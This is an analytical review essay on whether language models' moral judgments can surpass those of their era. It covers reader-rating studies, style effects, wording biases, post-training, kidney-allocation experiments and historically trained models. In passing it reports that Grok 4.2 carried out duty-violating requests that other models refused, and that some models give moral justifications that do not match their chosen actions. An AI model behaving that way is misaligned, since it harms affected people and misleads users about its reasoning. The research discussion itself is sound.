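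The two groups that read the advice answered the same question, so they can be compared more directly. Naming the sources raised the preference for Appiah by about seven percentage points. People who knew the sources also rated his advice 0.28 points more useful than GPT-4's. Those who didn't know rated GPT-4's advice 0.11 points more useful, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Meincke and colleagues describe the 46.3% in the last row as remaining "algorithm aversion", or reluctance to take advice because it comes from an algorithm. This is misleading, because people who did not know the source of the advice could not have rejected it for coming from an algorithm. They may have thought that Appiah gave better advice on those dilemmas.

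It is also unclear whether readers preferred GPT-4's advice when the sources were hidden. There were only 20 dilemmas, and preferences varied considerably between them. A rough calculation from the published model gives an interval of about 47% to 62% for GPT-4's share of preferences on dilemmas of this kind. Together with the pilot, this better supports the claim that lay readers find the two kinds of advice about equally useful than the claim that GPT-4's is superior.

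On four dilemmas, people who had read both answers with the sources named were less likely to choose the AI than people who had read neither answer. One of these dilemmas was about moving unattended beach gear, and another was about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. Meincke and colleagues observe that the four were less emotionally charged than the rest, and that Appiah gave clear directions on them while GPT-4 was more abstract. Because there were only four cases and the researchers had not planned to look for this pattern, it is a suggestion for further research.

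Raters may recognise the source of an answer even when it is hidden. After Aharoni and colleagues' participants had rated the answers, the researchers told them that a computer had written one in each pair and asked them which one. About 80% of the participants were right more than half the time. The differences they mentioned most often were word choice and length. Dillion and colleagues' raters could often identify the AI too.

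### Newer models and professional philosophers

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, and most of the raters in these studies were lay people. Two projects come closer to testing newer models against trained philosophers, though neither used philosophers as raters.

Kilov and colleagues ran a second experiment because they suspected that standard scenarios make moral reasoning too easy. The people who write these scenarios usually leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" or "lie" that point to what matters. So the researchers prepared 12 new scenarios without such words and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details. The same six models responded to them, as did members of the public and professional philosophers with expertise in ethics. The researchers again selected the best human responses, and 586 lay raters judged the results.

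This time three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score equivalent to winning about 41% of comparisons with a lay response. Claude and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at weighting the features. No model was significantly better or worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions, but Gemini was better at identifying missing information.

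Kilov and colleagues conclude that existing tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning because the tests already pick out the relevant details. This is plausible, but the new scenarios differed from the old ones in familiarity as well as in irrelevant detail. The old scenarios had all appeared in published research, so the models may have seen them in training, but they could not have seen the new ones. Adding irrelevant detail to the old scenarios and removing it from the new ones would help to distinguish these explanations.

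Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five skills. Training in moral philosophy may not help with everyday dilemmas, or lay raters may not notice or value what it adds. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. If it is the second, a tie between a model and a philosopher in lay ratings is weaker evidence of expertise than it seems.

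Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used philosophers' written standards to evaluate more recent models. They reanalysed MoReBench, a test for which Chiu and colleagues had philosophers write checklists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should include. Models' ordinary answers typically met only 60% to 75% of these criteria. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists and the models had written essays, so they asked the models to write checklists too.

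On 100 dilemmas, the checklists by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0% of what was in the philosophers' checklists, up from 70.9% for its ordinary answers. But LLaMA 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, reached 81.2%. Since such a weak model did nearly as well, coverage is probably a poor measure of how well a model reasons. A model can list honesty and loyalty without judging which matters more in the particular case.

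Zhu and Lazar also counted points that appeared in only one side's checklists. Across 11 models, they found 5,748 from the models and 2,542 from the philosophers. The models' total may overstate how many moral considerations the experts missed, because 2,559 of those points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way. Zhu and Lazar concede that some of the models' extra points may not count as substantive moral considerations. On consequences and harm, the philosophers had slightly more points of their own, 917 to 878.

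They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identify which of the philosophers' criteria were too specific to one line of argument and propose broader versions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The rewriting affected 44% of the criteria and raised the models' average score from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were probably too narrow, because MoReBench's instructions call for points that most good answers would include. But broader criteria are also easier to meet, and both models used in the revision were also among those tested.

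Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are significantly more capable at moral reasoning than researchers had believed. They acknowledge that without human answers to the same essay task, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is above or below human level. Language models did all the scoring, so the study provides no evidence of how philosophers would judge the answers. The 17 experts in the Wharton pilot are the only ethics specialists in any of these studies who compared a model's advice with a person's without knowing the source.

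### Individuals, experts and eras

These studies give reasonable evidence that models can beat the average author, the first achievement on the earlier list, when quality is measured by readers' approval. Aharoni and colleagues and Kilov and colleagues set a higher standard by selecting the best human answers from a pool, so their models were compared with a set of answers that may have been better than any single contributor's. But the contributors were students and survey participants, who are unlikely to be among the best moral writers in a model's corpus.

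The comparisons with Appiah come closer to showing the second achievement, beating the best single author. He is a distinguished philosopher, and lay readers rated the models' advice about as highly as his, or slightly higher. But nobody has shown that he gives better advice than everyone else whose writing went into GPT-4.

None of the studies compares a model with its era's collective view. To do so, researchers would need to establish that view for each question and then examine the cases where the model disagrees with it. Appiah's advice can't substitute for the collective view, because a columnist may follow prevailing opinion on one dilemma and reject it on another. For example, when readers chose between his advice and GPT-4's about the Confederate site, their choice did not show whether either answer differed from what most people now write about such places.

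## What do those ratings measure, and could they detect a judgment ahead of its time?

A reader's rating of moral advice can reflect how well the advice is written, who the reader thinks wrote it, whether the reader already agreed with it, and how good it is. The studies described above mostly report these influences combined. To show that a model had surpassed its era, researchers would have to separate the quality of the advice from the other influences on questions that the readers themselves get wrong.

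### Style and suspicion

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, the reply to Aharoni and colleagues, appeared in the same journal in November 2025. It attributes the preference for GPT-4's answers to style, and notes that participants could tell them from the students' answers. Participants may have been responding to whatever difference they noticed. But the answers may have differed in substance as well as style, so the fact that participants could tell them apart doesn't by itself show that style produced the preference.

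Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, examined style more directly. They collected yes-or-no verdicts, with short written justifications, from 30 people and two older OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Some of the 60 scenarios had no moral content. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and the hardest were "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Another 153 participants then guessed whether a person or a machine had written each response, with a small bonus for correct guesses, and reported whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

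They guessed correctly 64% of the time for davinci-002 and 71% for davinci-003. They were more likely to guess that a person had written a response if it was short, contained typos or used the first person. But length and typos did not predict whether they agreed with the response, although the paper's abstract implies otherwise.

Participants agreed more with people's responses when a scenario had no moral content, and more with the models' responses in the personal dilemmas. To test whether wording mattered, Garcia and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to shorten davinci-002's responses and add typos. Another 77 participants then showed no clear preference between the rewritten responses and people's in the personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues conclude that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems. This inference is shaky because davinci-002 had no statistically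 reliable lead in those dilemmas before the rewriting either. Only davinci-003 did, and the researchers did not rewrite its responses.

Davinci-003 may have led because it gave the verdict most readers already favoured in the hard cases. In the personal dilemmas, it approved of harming one person to save others less often than people did. Participants tended to disagree with justifications that used words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", and to agree with those that mentioned "murder". Comparing only responses with the same verdict would test this explanation.

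Participants also agreed less with responses they believed a machine had written, whoever the real author was, which Garcia and colleagues call an anti-AI bias. But they measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, so some participants may have guessed that a response came from a machine because they disliked the response. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing who saw the sources' names, and naming the sources still shifted preferences towards Appiah. A recognisable machine style could therefore lower a model's ratings as well as raise them.

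The best evidence against a purely stylistic explanation comes from the same researchers' comparisons with Appiah. GPT-4 had one of his replies to imitate, and readers still rated its advice as equal to his or slightly better. A generic chatbot style can't easily explain that result, but one example would not remove every difference in wording. Kilov and colleagues concede that style may have influenced their own results, and they suggest a cleaner test in which a model rephrases the human answers or people rephrase the model's.

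PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which a chatbot's conversational style alone had little effect on how moral people thought it was. People paid more attention to whether its tone matched its moral choices. The study asked people what they thought of the chatbot, not how good its advice was, so it is only indirect evidence against the style critique.

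### One columnist as the standard

Even if readers ignored style, Appiah's column would be a limited standard. He answers newspaper readers' private dilemmas briefly and for a general audience. His philosophical books would be a harder comparison, as would the best work of Kant or Mill. A model that matches the column can write a good advice column but may still fall short of the best human ethical thought.

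Private dilemmas are also a poor place to look for an era's shared mistakes. Someone who asks about a neighbour's beach chairs takes property law for granted, and someone giving a helpful answer usually does too. Kilov and colleagues kept to dealings between individuals, partly to avoid confusing moral questions with legal, institutional and political ones. This is reasonable for a test of everyday advice. But slavery was a legal and political institution, so a similar test in 1850 might have included a dilemma about a broken promise between two planters and none about whether they should own people.

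Some of the test material may have been familiar to the models. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' moral competence and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training. Using columns published after a model's release, as the Wharton researchers did, reduces but does not remove this risk, because a new dilemma can resemble an old one closely enough for a model to reuse Appiah's earlier advice.

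Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that people who read quickly might have trouble accepting an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time. He called it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average judgment of casual crowd workers is more reliable than Appiah's. His warning is fair, but he describes only a possibility, and the article gives no example of a flaw that raters missed. Hurried readers could also overlook the merits of a model's answer.

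In the same article, the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff says language models have "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations". He argues that a person can learn from only so many books and social experiences, while a model has access to most of what is on the internet. This is close to the pooling argument and has the same difficulty with shared mistakes. It best supports his more modest claim that models reason about morality much better than the average person. According to the article, Dillion and colleagues themselves cite earlier studies in which models showed prejudice and were less aligned with non-Western populations.

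### Why readers may mark down a better answer

The harder problem is that the readers belong to the era whose views are in question, and better writers and more careful readers would not change that.

Imagine a similar study in 1850. A man writes to a newspaper that his neighbour is selling an enslaved family, and asks whether it would be wrong to buy them. One answer says that he may, provided he keeps the family together and treats them kindly. The other says that nobody can rightfully own a person, so if he pays for the family he must free them. Both answers are equally well written. Of the 100 readers who rate them, 80 think slavery is acceptable and 20 think it is wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, each reader gives a 5 to the answer they agree with and a 3 to the other.

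The first answer averages 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6, and the second averages 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. A model that aggregated the opinions of its era well would give something like the first answer, a humane version of the majority's opinion, while a model that surpassed its era would give the second and score 1.2 points lower. High ratings therefore don't show that a model has surpassed its era, because successful aggregation would produce them.

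This argument assumes that readers reward agreement, as Aharoni and colleagues' trained raters did when they picked the best student answers. But readers can also recognise a good argument for a view they reject. A simple formula allows for both:

average rating = a + b × s + c × g

Here s is the share of readers who already agree with the answer's verdict, and g is 1 for the better of two answers and 0 for the worse. The number b is how much readers reward agreement, c is how much they reward quality, and a is the rating an answer gets without either. In the 1850 example, a is 3, b is 2 and c is 0.

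The table gives the predicted ratings for three kinds of reader when 80% of them hold the majority verdict.

| What readers reward | Majority right: better answer | Majority right: worse answer | Majority wrong: better answer | Majority wrong: worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only (b = 2, c = 0) | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Quality only (b = 0, c = 2) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Both (b = 2, c = 1) | 5.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

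When the majority is right, all three kinds of reader prefer the majority's answer. If it is right on 45 questions out of 50, readers who care only about quality will give the majority's answers an average of 4.8 and the minority's 3.2. Ratings that rise with closeness to the majority verdict therefore don't prove that readers are biased. The three hypotheses' predictions differ clearly only on the five questions the majority gets wrong, and researchers can't identify those questions without some other way of knowing the right answers.

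The formula also shows how good readers' judgment would have to be. If a share m of them makes the same mistake, the worse answer gets a + bm and the better one gets a + b(1 − m) + c. The better answer wins only if:

c > b(2m − 1)

If b is 2, quality must be worth more than 0.2 points when 55% of readers share the mistake, 1.2 when 80% do, and 1.8 when 95% do. Ratings might therefore detect a correction to a mistake that readers were close to abandoning, but would probably miss a correction to one that almost everyone still makes.

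Averaging over many dilemmas makes detection even harder. On the 50 questions above, quality-only readers would give an average of 4.8 to a model that always followed the majority and 5.0 to one that also got the other five questions right. Agreement-only readers would give the same two models 4.6 and about 4.5. The Wharton pilot could not have detected differences this small, because its 95% interval was ±0.37 points.

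A different panel in 1850 could have recognised the second answer as better. In the hypothetical community described earlier, 40 of the 100 people were enslaved. Free readers there would have preferred the first answer by two to one, but a panel of all 100 would have preferred the second by 60 to 40. The result therefore depends on who the raters are as well as when they live. Most of Kilov and colleagues' raters lived in the United States and Canada in one experiment and in the United Kingdom in the other, which leaves out most of the world's moral traditions. One remedy is to include everyone a practice affects, but pigs and people not yet born cannot serve as raters.

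### Ratings after a debate

People sometimes change their minds when they hear a good argument, so ratings taken after a debate might contain information that first impressions lack. Suppose the 100 readers of 1850 hear capable advocates for both answers. Afterwards, 20 of the 80 who accepted slavery oppose it, and one of the 20 who opposed it accepts it. A vote would still favour accepting slavery, by 61 to 39, but the case against it persuaded 25% of those who had accepted it, while the case for it persuaded only 5% of those who had opposed it.

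Researchers would need to compare these rates, not just the totals. If 10% of each side had switched, acceptance would have fallen to 74 because more people started on the accepting side.

Even a difference in rates could be due to rhetoric. Terwiesch told Scientific American that a persuasive person could persuade him that their ethical advice was good. The same article mentions a preprint by Carlos Carrasco-Farré, who argues that language models are already as persuasive as people. Having one model argue both sides would make the contest fairer, as long as it argued equally well for each.

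A real debate can also fail to correct a mistake. In January 1832, a few months after Nat Turner led a revolt of enslaved people, Virginia's House of Delegates debated slavery for about two weeks. The delegates were all white men, and many of them owned slaves. They rejected a proposal to move towards abolition by 73 votes to 58, though an observer might have inferred from the size of the minority that the case for slavery was in some difficulty.

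Asking readers to judge an argument separately from its verdict could help. Garcia and colleagues asked about both but averaged the two replies into one score. That average hides useful information when a reader rejects the conclusion but can't find anything wrong with the reasoning.

Researchers could also measure, without settling any moral question, how well readers judge arguments. They could show readers two arguments for the same verdict, one containing a deliberate fallacy, and see how much lower they rate the flawed one. This would give a rough estimate of c in the formula, at least for flaws of that kind. It would not show whether those readers would notice a false premise they all believed.

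### Scoring the reasoning

In Snoswell and colleagues' survey, 52 of the 69 papers compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowds or experts. A model that corrected a mistake in the standard would lose marks on such a test. Only 10 papers assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral limits whether or not it matched a reference. Snoswell and colleagues want more tests like these because reasonable people can disagree about morality. But an era's mistakes can also affect what people consider reasonable. Many white Southerners in 1850 regarded abolitionists as dangerous fanatics, and a panel of them might have ruled out the second answer.

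Kilov and colleagues give a good reason for assessing more than verdicts. They point out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Their method scores five skills separately, so a reader can credit an answer for including an important point even while rejecting its conclusion.

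The method reduces the problem of shared error but does not remove it, because the raters still decide what is morally relevant. The answer that condemns buying the enslaved family might treat the family's own wishes as the most important fact. Raters who thought an enslaved person's consent counted for nothing would see this as a distraction, and might give a higher score to an answer that carefully weighed the price and the buyer's debts.

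*Crocodile Tears*, by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, faces a similar difficulty. It tested whether four models distinguish "tragic" trade-offs, such as choosing between workers' safety and the environment, from "routine" ones, such as choosing between higher pay and a shorter commute. People in earlier research found the tragic choices harder. The models rated the two kinds about equally hard, at 4.7 and 4.9 on the paper's scale, and chose between the tragic options with more certainty than people did. Hubbard and colleagues say this discrepancy raises questions about the models' coherence and makes them less trustworthy. That may be right, but a test that treats the usual human response as normal could also count against moral reformers, who can be sure about choices that trouble everyone else.

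Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). Roughly, a model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it gives them because of the considerations that matter morally. Readers' ratings are mainly evidence of performance, because someone who sees only a finished answer can't tell whether the reasons in it played any part in producing the verdict.

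Other researchers have found signs that a model can perform well on moral questions without being competent at moral judgment. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses could depend on whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)", a difference that a competent judge would ignore because it has no moral importance.

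In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues classified more than 600 responses from 13 models using Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Most responses fell into the two highest stages, which appeal to principles that can override law and convention. Most adults reason at the fourth stage, which stresses law and social order. Yet some models repeatedly chose actions that did not fit their stated justifications. Kasat and colleagues suggest that these models have learned to sound morally mature without reasoning that way. Readers could easily mistake this kind of language for a judgment ahead of its time. The evidence is limited, though, because language models did the scoring and all six dilemmas were classics.

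Tests of competence can therefore expose a false claim that a model has surpassed its era. If a model condemned slavery under one set of labels and defended it under another, nobody should credit it with a moral insight. Passing such a test proves much less than failing it, because a model could respond reliably to every consideration its era recognised and still miss one that the era ignored.

The limits of these tests also matter for training. Snoswell and colleagues note that judging an answer is easier than producing one, so developers can use good judges to train better models. If the judges preferred the first answer about the enslaved family, training on their ratings would make a model less likely to give the second.

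Checks on consistency depend least on what readers already believe. A reader in 1850 could have accepted Douglass's point about the foreign and domestic slave trades without opposing slavery. That reader could then have marked down any answer that condemned one trade and excused the other without giving a reason. But an answer that defended both trades would also have passed this check, and readers could have ruled it out only by relying on their existing moral views.

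## When a model disagrees with the public, has it improved on the public's view?

Language models often give moral judgments that differ from the average of public opinion, so they aren't simply reporting that average. But disagreement alone does not make a model better than the public. The model may be reacting to the wording of the question, or the people who wrote its corpus may differ from the people surveyed. Its developers may also have added their own values in post-training. The model is likely to have reasoned its way to a different answer only if none of these explains the difference.

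### How far models depart from public judgment

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study led by Matthew Grizzard and published in *Scientific Reports*. The researchers compared ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts better than people did, and bad acts worse.

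Both findings can be true because correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If people rate three acts at −2, 1 and 2, and a model rates them at −4, 2 and 4, the correlation is perfect although every rating differs.

A model's ratings can be more extreme than the public's average without reflecting moral insight. Suppose 80% of people rate an act at −4 and 20% rate it at 1, for an average of −3. A model that gives the most common rating will answer −4, which differs from the average but matches what most people said.

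One model used nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. The university treats this as a lack of nuance. Some of the gap is to be expected, because averaging many ratings can produce fractional values that a single rater would rarely use.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and compared the answers with those of people in earlier experiments. In one set of 14 questions, the patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. The models generally shared people's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers, but agreed with people less reliably about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, whereas most people preferred those with more.

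The differences between models and people grew when several considerations conflicted. In another experiment, 289 people compared every possible pair of eight patient profiles. They usually gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the opposite. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the one who rarely drank. People were more flexible, and sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

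The models' answers also varied less than the public's. Across the 14 questions, people chose the less popular patient 17.31% of the time. When each model answered the same questions 60 times at temperature 1, it departed from its usual choice in only 0.24% to 6.19% of its answers. This compares differences between people with variation within one model, but Dickerson and colleagues argue that it is the relevant comparison when many users consult the same model.

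Lowering the temperature to about 0.45 would shrink a 17.31% minority on a single question to GPT-4o's figure of 2.98%, according to the formula given earlier. The researchers sampled at 1, so something else must have narrowed the answers, such as post-training or a corpus less divided than the people in the experiment.

When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people often took it and models rarely did. Replacing the coin with options such as "I need more information" made little difference. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may express indecision to avoid accepting agency. If so, a model that chose decisively for good reasons might be doing better than they did, but the experiment doesn't show that the models had good reasons.

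Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions. The models became up to about 20 percentage points more accurate at predicting people's choices, and they began to choose the coin. But more than 60% of their coin flips came on questions where the person had made a choice instead.

### Bias from wording

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found departures from public judgment much harder to defend. They first gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In the dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could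 reverse their advice. A third, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

Asking a question both ways separates a model's bias toward inaction from its bias toward answering "no". Suppose a model recommends reporting a colleague's fraud 30% of the time when asked "Should I report it?" and 50% of the time when asked "Should I stay silent?" Researchers can compare the average, 40%, with people's rate to measure the bias toward inaction. The 20-point gap measures the bias toward "no", because "no" means staying silent in the first case and reporting in the second.

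The preference for "no" can't be a moral improvement, since the facts of the case are the same under both wordings. The preference for inaction is more debatable, because many philosophers think doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so this principle doesn't explain the pattern well.

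The models were also more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, such as saving water in a drought. This looks more like an improvement on the public's view. However, a model that recommends giving money away has none to lose, so its advice doesn't show that it has overcome the selfishness that holds people back.

Wording can create false agreement as well as false disagreement. Oh and Demberg conclude from their work on answer labels that earlier findings about how closely models match human moral judgments are invalid, because the way researchers presented the options distorted the results.

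### A corpus unlike the surveyed public

A model can also disagree with a survey because the people who wrote its corpus aren't representative of the people surveyed. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 80% of people approve of a practice in one but only 30% in the other. A survey of both would find 55% approval. If the first country produced 90% of the text, and each country's text matched its population's views, approval in the corpus would be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. A model that learned this proportion exactly would differ from the public by 20 percentage points without having reasoned about the practice.

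There is some evidence of such a skew. In a study described by Dolan (2026) in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of other societies. An unbalanced corpus would produce this pattern, though post-training could also contribute.

Surveys are skewed too. Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge that their human data came mainly from Western, educated and relatively wealthy populations. A model that gave more weight to dependents than these participants did might match public opinion elsewhere. Researchers who claim that a model disagrees with "the public" therefore need to specify which public they mean.

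### Values from post-training

Cheung and colleagues' fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version adapted for use as a chatbot showed the biases towards inaction and "no". The version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, which researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. Since all three learned from the same original corpus, the corpus alone can't explain the biases. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that post-training produced the biases.

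Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out how post-training can change a model's views. A common method rewards answers that people prefer, and penalises the model for moving far from the probabilities it started with. In the ideal case, the new probability of answer y to question x is:

new(y|x) ∝ old(y|x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

Here r is the reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. The symbol ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to one.

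Suppose a model has learned from its corpus to call a practice "acceptable" 90% of the time and "wrong" 10% of the time, and that post-training gives "wrong" a reward 0.1 higher. At β = 10, the probability of "wrong" rises to about 23%. At β = 50, it reaches about 94%. Someone who saw only the finished chatbot might conclude that it had found a better minority view in its corpus, but the change came from a small difference in reward, which could just as easily have suppressed a better view.

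To test this kind of effect, Dierking and colleagues trained three models towards one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. They used everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, and kept all questions about work and family out of training. When they trained the models directly on the chosen side's answers, the models soon gave that side's answer to nearly all the new questions, even if they had leaned the other way before. As training continued, the models also became worse at answering from the opposite side when instructed to, and at recognising which answer belonged to that side.

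These losses were partly reversible. In the most heavily trained versions of Llama 3.1, the abilities to recognise and to follow both sides had fallen to near zero. A small amount of further training on recognition questions restored both to over 90% and left the default answers mostly unchanged. A view can therefore be missing from a chatbot's answers even though the model could easily recover it.

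Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on one side at a time, and they caution that commercial post-training combines many objectives. They also propose a method that lets developers set how often each perspective appears. This could preserve minority views, but the developers would have to choose the proportions.

Differences between companies' chatbots also suggest that developers shape moral answers. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, Benedict Brady's set of 100 scenarios, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would violate a moral duty, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach the most when instructions favoured duties or outcomes.

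Claude differed most from the other models on honesty. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company wants it to have, calls for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in typical human ethics. Claude's refusals fit that instruction, so they are weak evidence of what it learned from its corpus. The companies' corpora may also differ, and the three models that scored the benchmark came from companies whose models it tested. Still, a written instruction to exceed ordinary standards is a simpler explanation than moral discovery.

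Successive versions of a model can give different verdicts. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Proprietary models and larger open models were fairly close to human judgments, but updating a model did not necessarily bring it closer. A change of verdict after an update is therefore not, by itself, evidence of moral progress.

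Testing models before post-training would help separate the developers' values from those in the corpus. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, look for moral reasoning in such models by searching for coherent answers without human supervision. But if the benchmarks' correct answers come from present-day people, a high score would show agreement with those people rather than improvement on their views.

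### Can models find taboos worth questioning?

An informal exercise called "Token and Taboo" tested whether models could identify taboos that might deserve questioning, an ability that moral reasoning may need. The rationale was that moral progress sometimes requires people to discuss ideas their society treats as unspeakable. The prompt gave the example of Casimir Liszinski, whom the Polish authorities executed for atheism in 1689. It limited answers to taboos on discussing an idea, rather than on doing something, and excluded beliefs that any large group already held.

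The experimenter ran the prompt ten times on each of three Claude models and two OpenAI models, then judged whether each answer was a genuine taboo, a mistake or a repetition. One rule of thumb was whether the experimenter would feel uncomfortable posting the idea in public. The models often found genuine taboos, though GPT-4o seemed to do worst. Some mistakes were obvious, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's claim, in response to an earlier version of the prompt, that it was taboo to say a person can have a deeper relationship with another person than with a dog.

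The exercise gives no good evidence that any answer went beyond positions already argued in print. It excluded beliefs held by large groups but not ideas argued only by philosophers, small movements or cranks, and the experimenter did not search for earlier statements of the ideas. The experimenter suspected that the models had read a list of taboos that the psychologist Steven Pinker published in 2006. One reader reported having seen people openly question every published example. This is only an anecdote, but a model usually needs some text about an idea to learn that it is taboo, even if the text only denounces it.

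At most, then, the models retrieved minority views. The experimenter also points out that listing taboos is different from identifying which are irrational. The models raised these doubts only after the user asked for taboos to question.

### When a departure counts as an improvement

A model's disagreement with the public should count as an improvement only if it persists when the question is reworded, rests on reasons that withstand criticism, and is better by a stated standard. Requiring stability under rewording rules out disagreements that come from a model's preference for answering "no", but a model can easily be stable without moral insight. DeepSeek's models, for example, always chose the younger patient, and training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgment.

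Testing a model's reasons is harder. *Do language models have consistent moral views?* describes a small informal trial in which three models answered ten yes-or-no dilemmas three times each, then again after reading a strong counterargument. Someone has to check whether a model's reply answers the objection, because the model might keep its verdict out of stubbornness or change it in response to a good objection. For instance, if a model defended a rule that the younger patient always comes first, it would have to explain why a 30-year-old should get a kidney ahead of a 31-year-old who would benefit far more.

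The model's factual claims need the same scrutiny, because an argument like Alexander Stephens's, which was consistent but rested on a false premise, would pass a stability test.

The kidney study shows why the standard has to be explicit. On the questions that divided people most, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited. That could be an improvement on the public's view if the aim is to save as many years of life as possible, but it is worse if patients who have waited longest have a stronger claim.

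Even if a departure passed all three tests, we could learn little from it about the corpus. If critics agreed that Claude's refusal to deceive was stable, well argued and better than ordinary practice by a standard of honesty they could defend, Claude's conduct would improve on the public's in that respect. But much of the credit might belong to the people who wrote its constitution. To find out whether the model could have learned the same standard from the corpus alone, researchers would need to look for it in a version without Anthropic's post-training.

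## What have models trained only on historical text shown, and what would be a fair test?

The most direct way to test whether a language model can surpass the moral views of its era is to use one trained only on text from before a past date. Nobody can be sure which widely shared moral views of 2026 are mistakes, and today's raters would share them. But most people today reject many moral views that were common in 1850 and know how opinion changed afterwards, so they can compare the model's verdicts with later views that its corpus should not contain. Several such models exist, but no published study appears to have used one for this test.

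Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, proposed models of this kind in a talk called *Vintage Large Language Models*. A model whose text stopped in 2019 could try to forecast the pandemic as evidence came in, and one whose text stopped in 1989 could try to reinvent the web or quantum computing. He also suggested training a model on old Western and Chinese texts together, which no scholar of the time could have read side by side. He did not propose testing moral judgment, but the method extends to it fairly easily. The main complication is that researchers would need a standard for what counts as a better moral verdict, whereas they can check a reinvented law of physics by experiment.

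A test needs a model that never learned anything from after the period in question. Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1850 would cost much less, but Yakura and colleagues note that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge.

### What the existing models reveal

Talkie, the model trained on English text from before 1931, has produced the most evidence about moral attitudes. In Yakura and colleagues' experiment, 240 people tried to predict the moral verdicts of either talkie or GPT-5.5. Before and after the task, they rated how much people of a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who worked with talkie, and only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who worked with GPT-5.5. Talkie's verdicts apparently struck people as worse than they expected of the period. But the effect could come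 partly from talkie's style or limited ability, which the experiment could not rule out because no available model differs from talkie only in its training cutoff.

The experiment found no sign that talkie's moral judgment surpasses that of its era, but it wasn't designed to look for one. Because it focused on talkie's most common verdicts, it would have missed any better answers that talkie gave less often.

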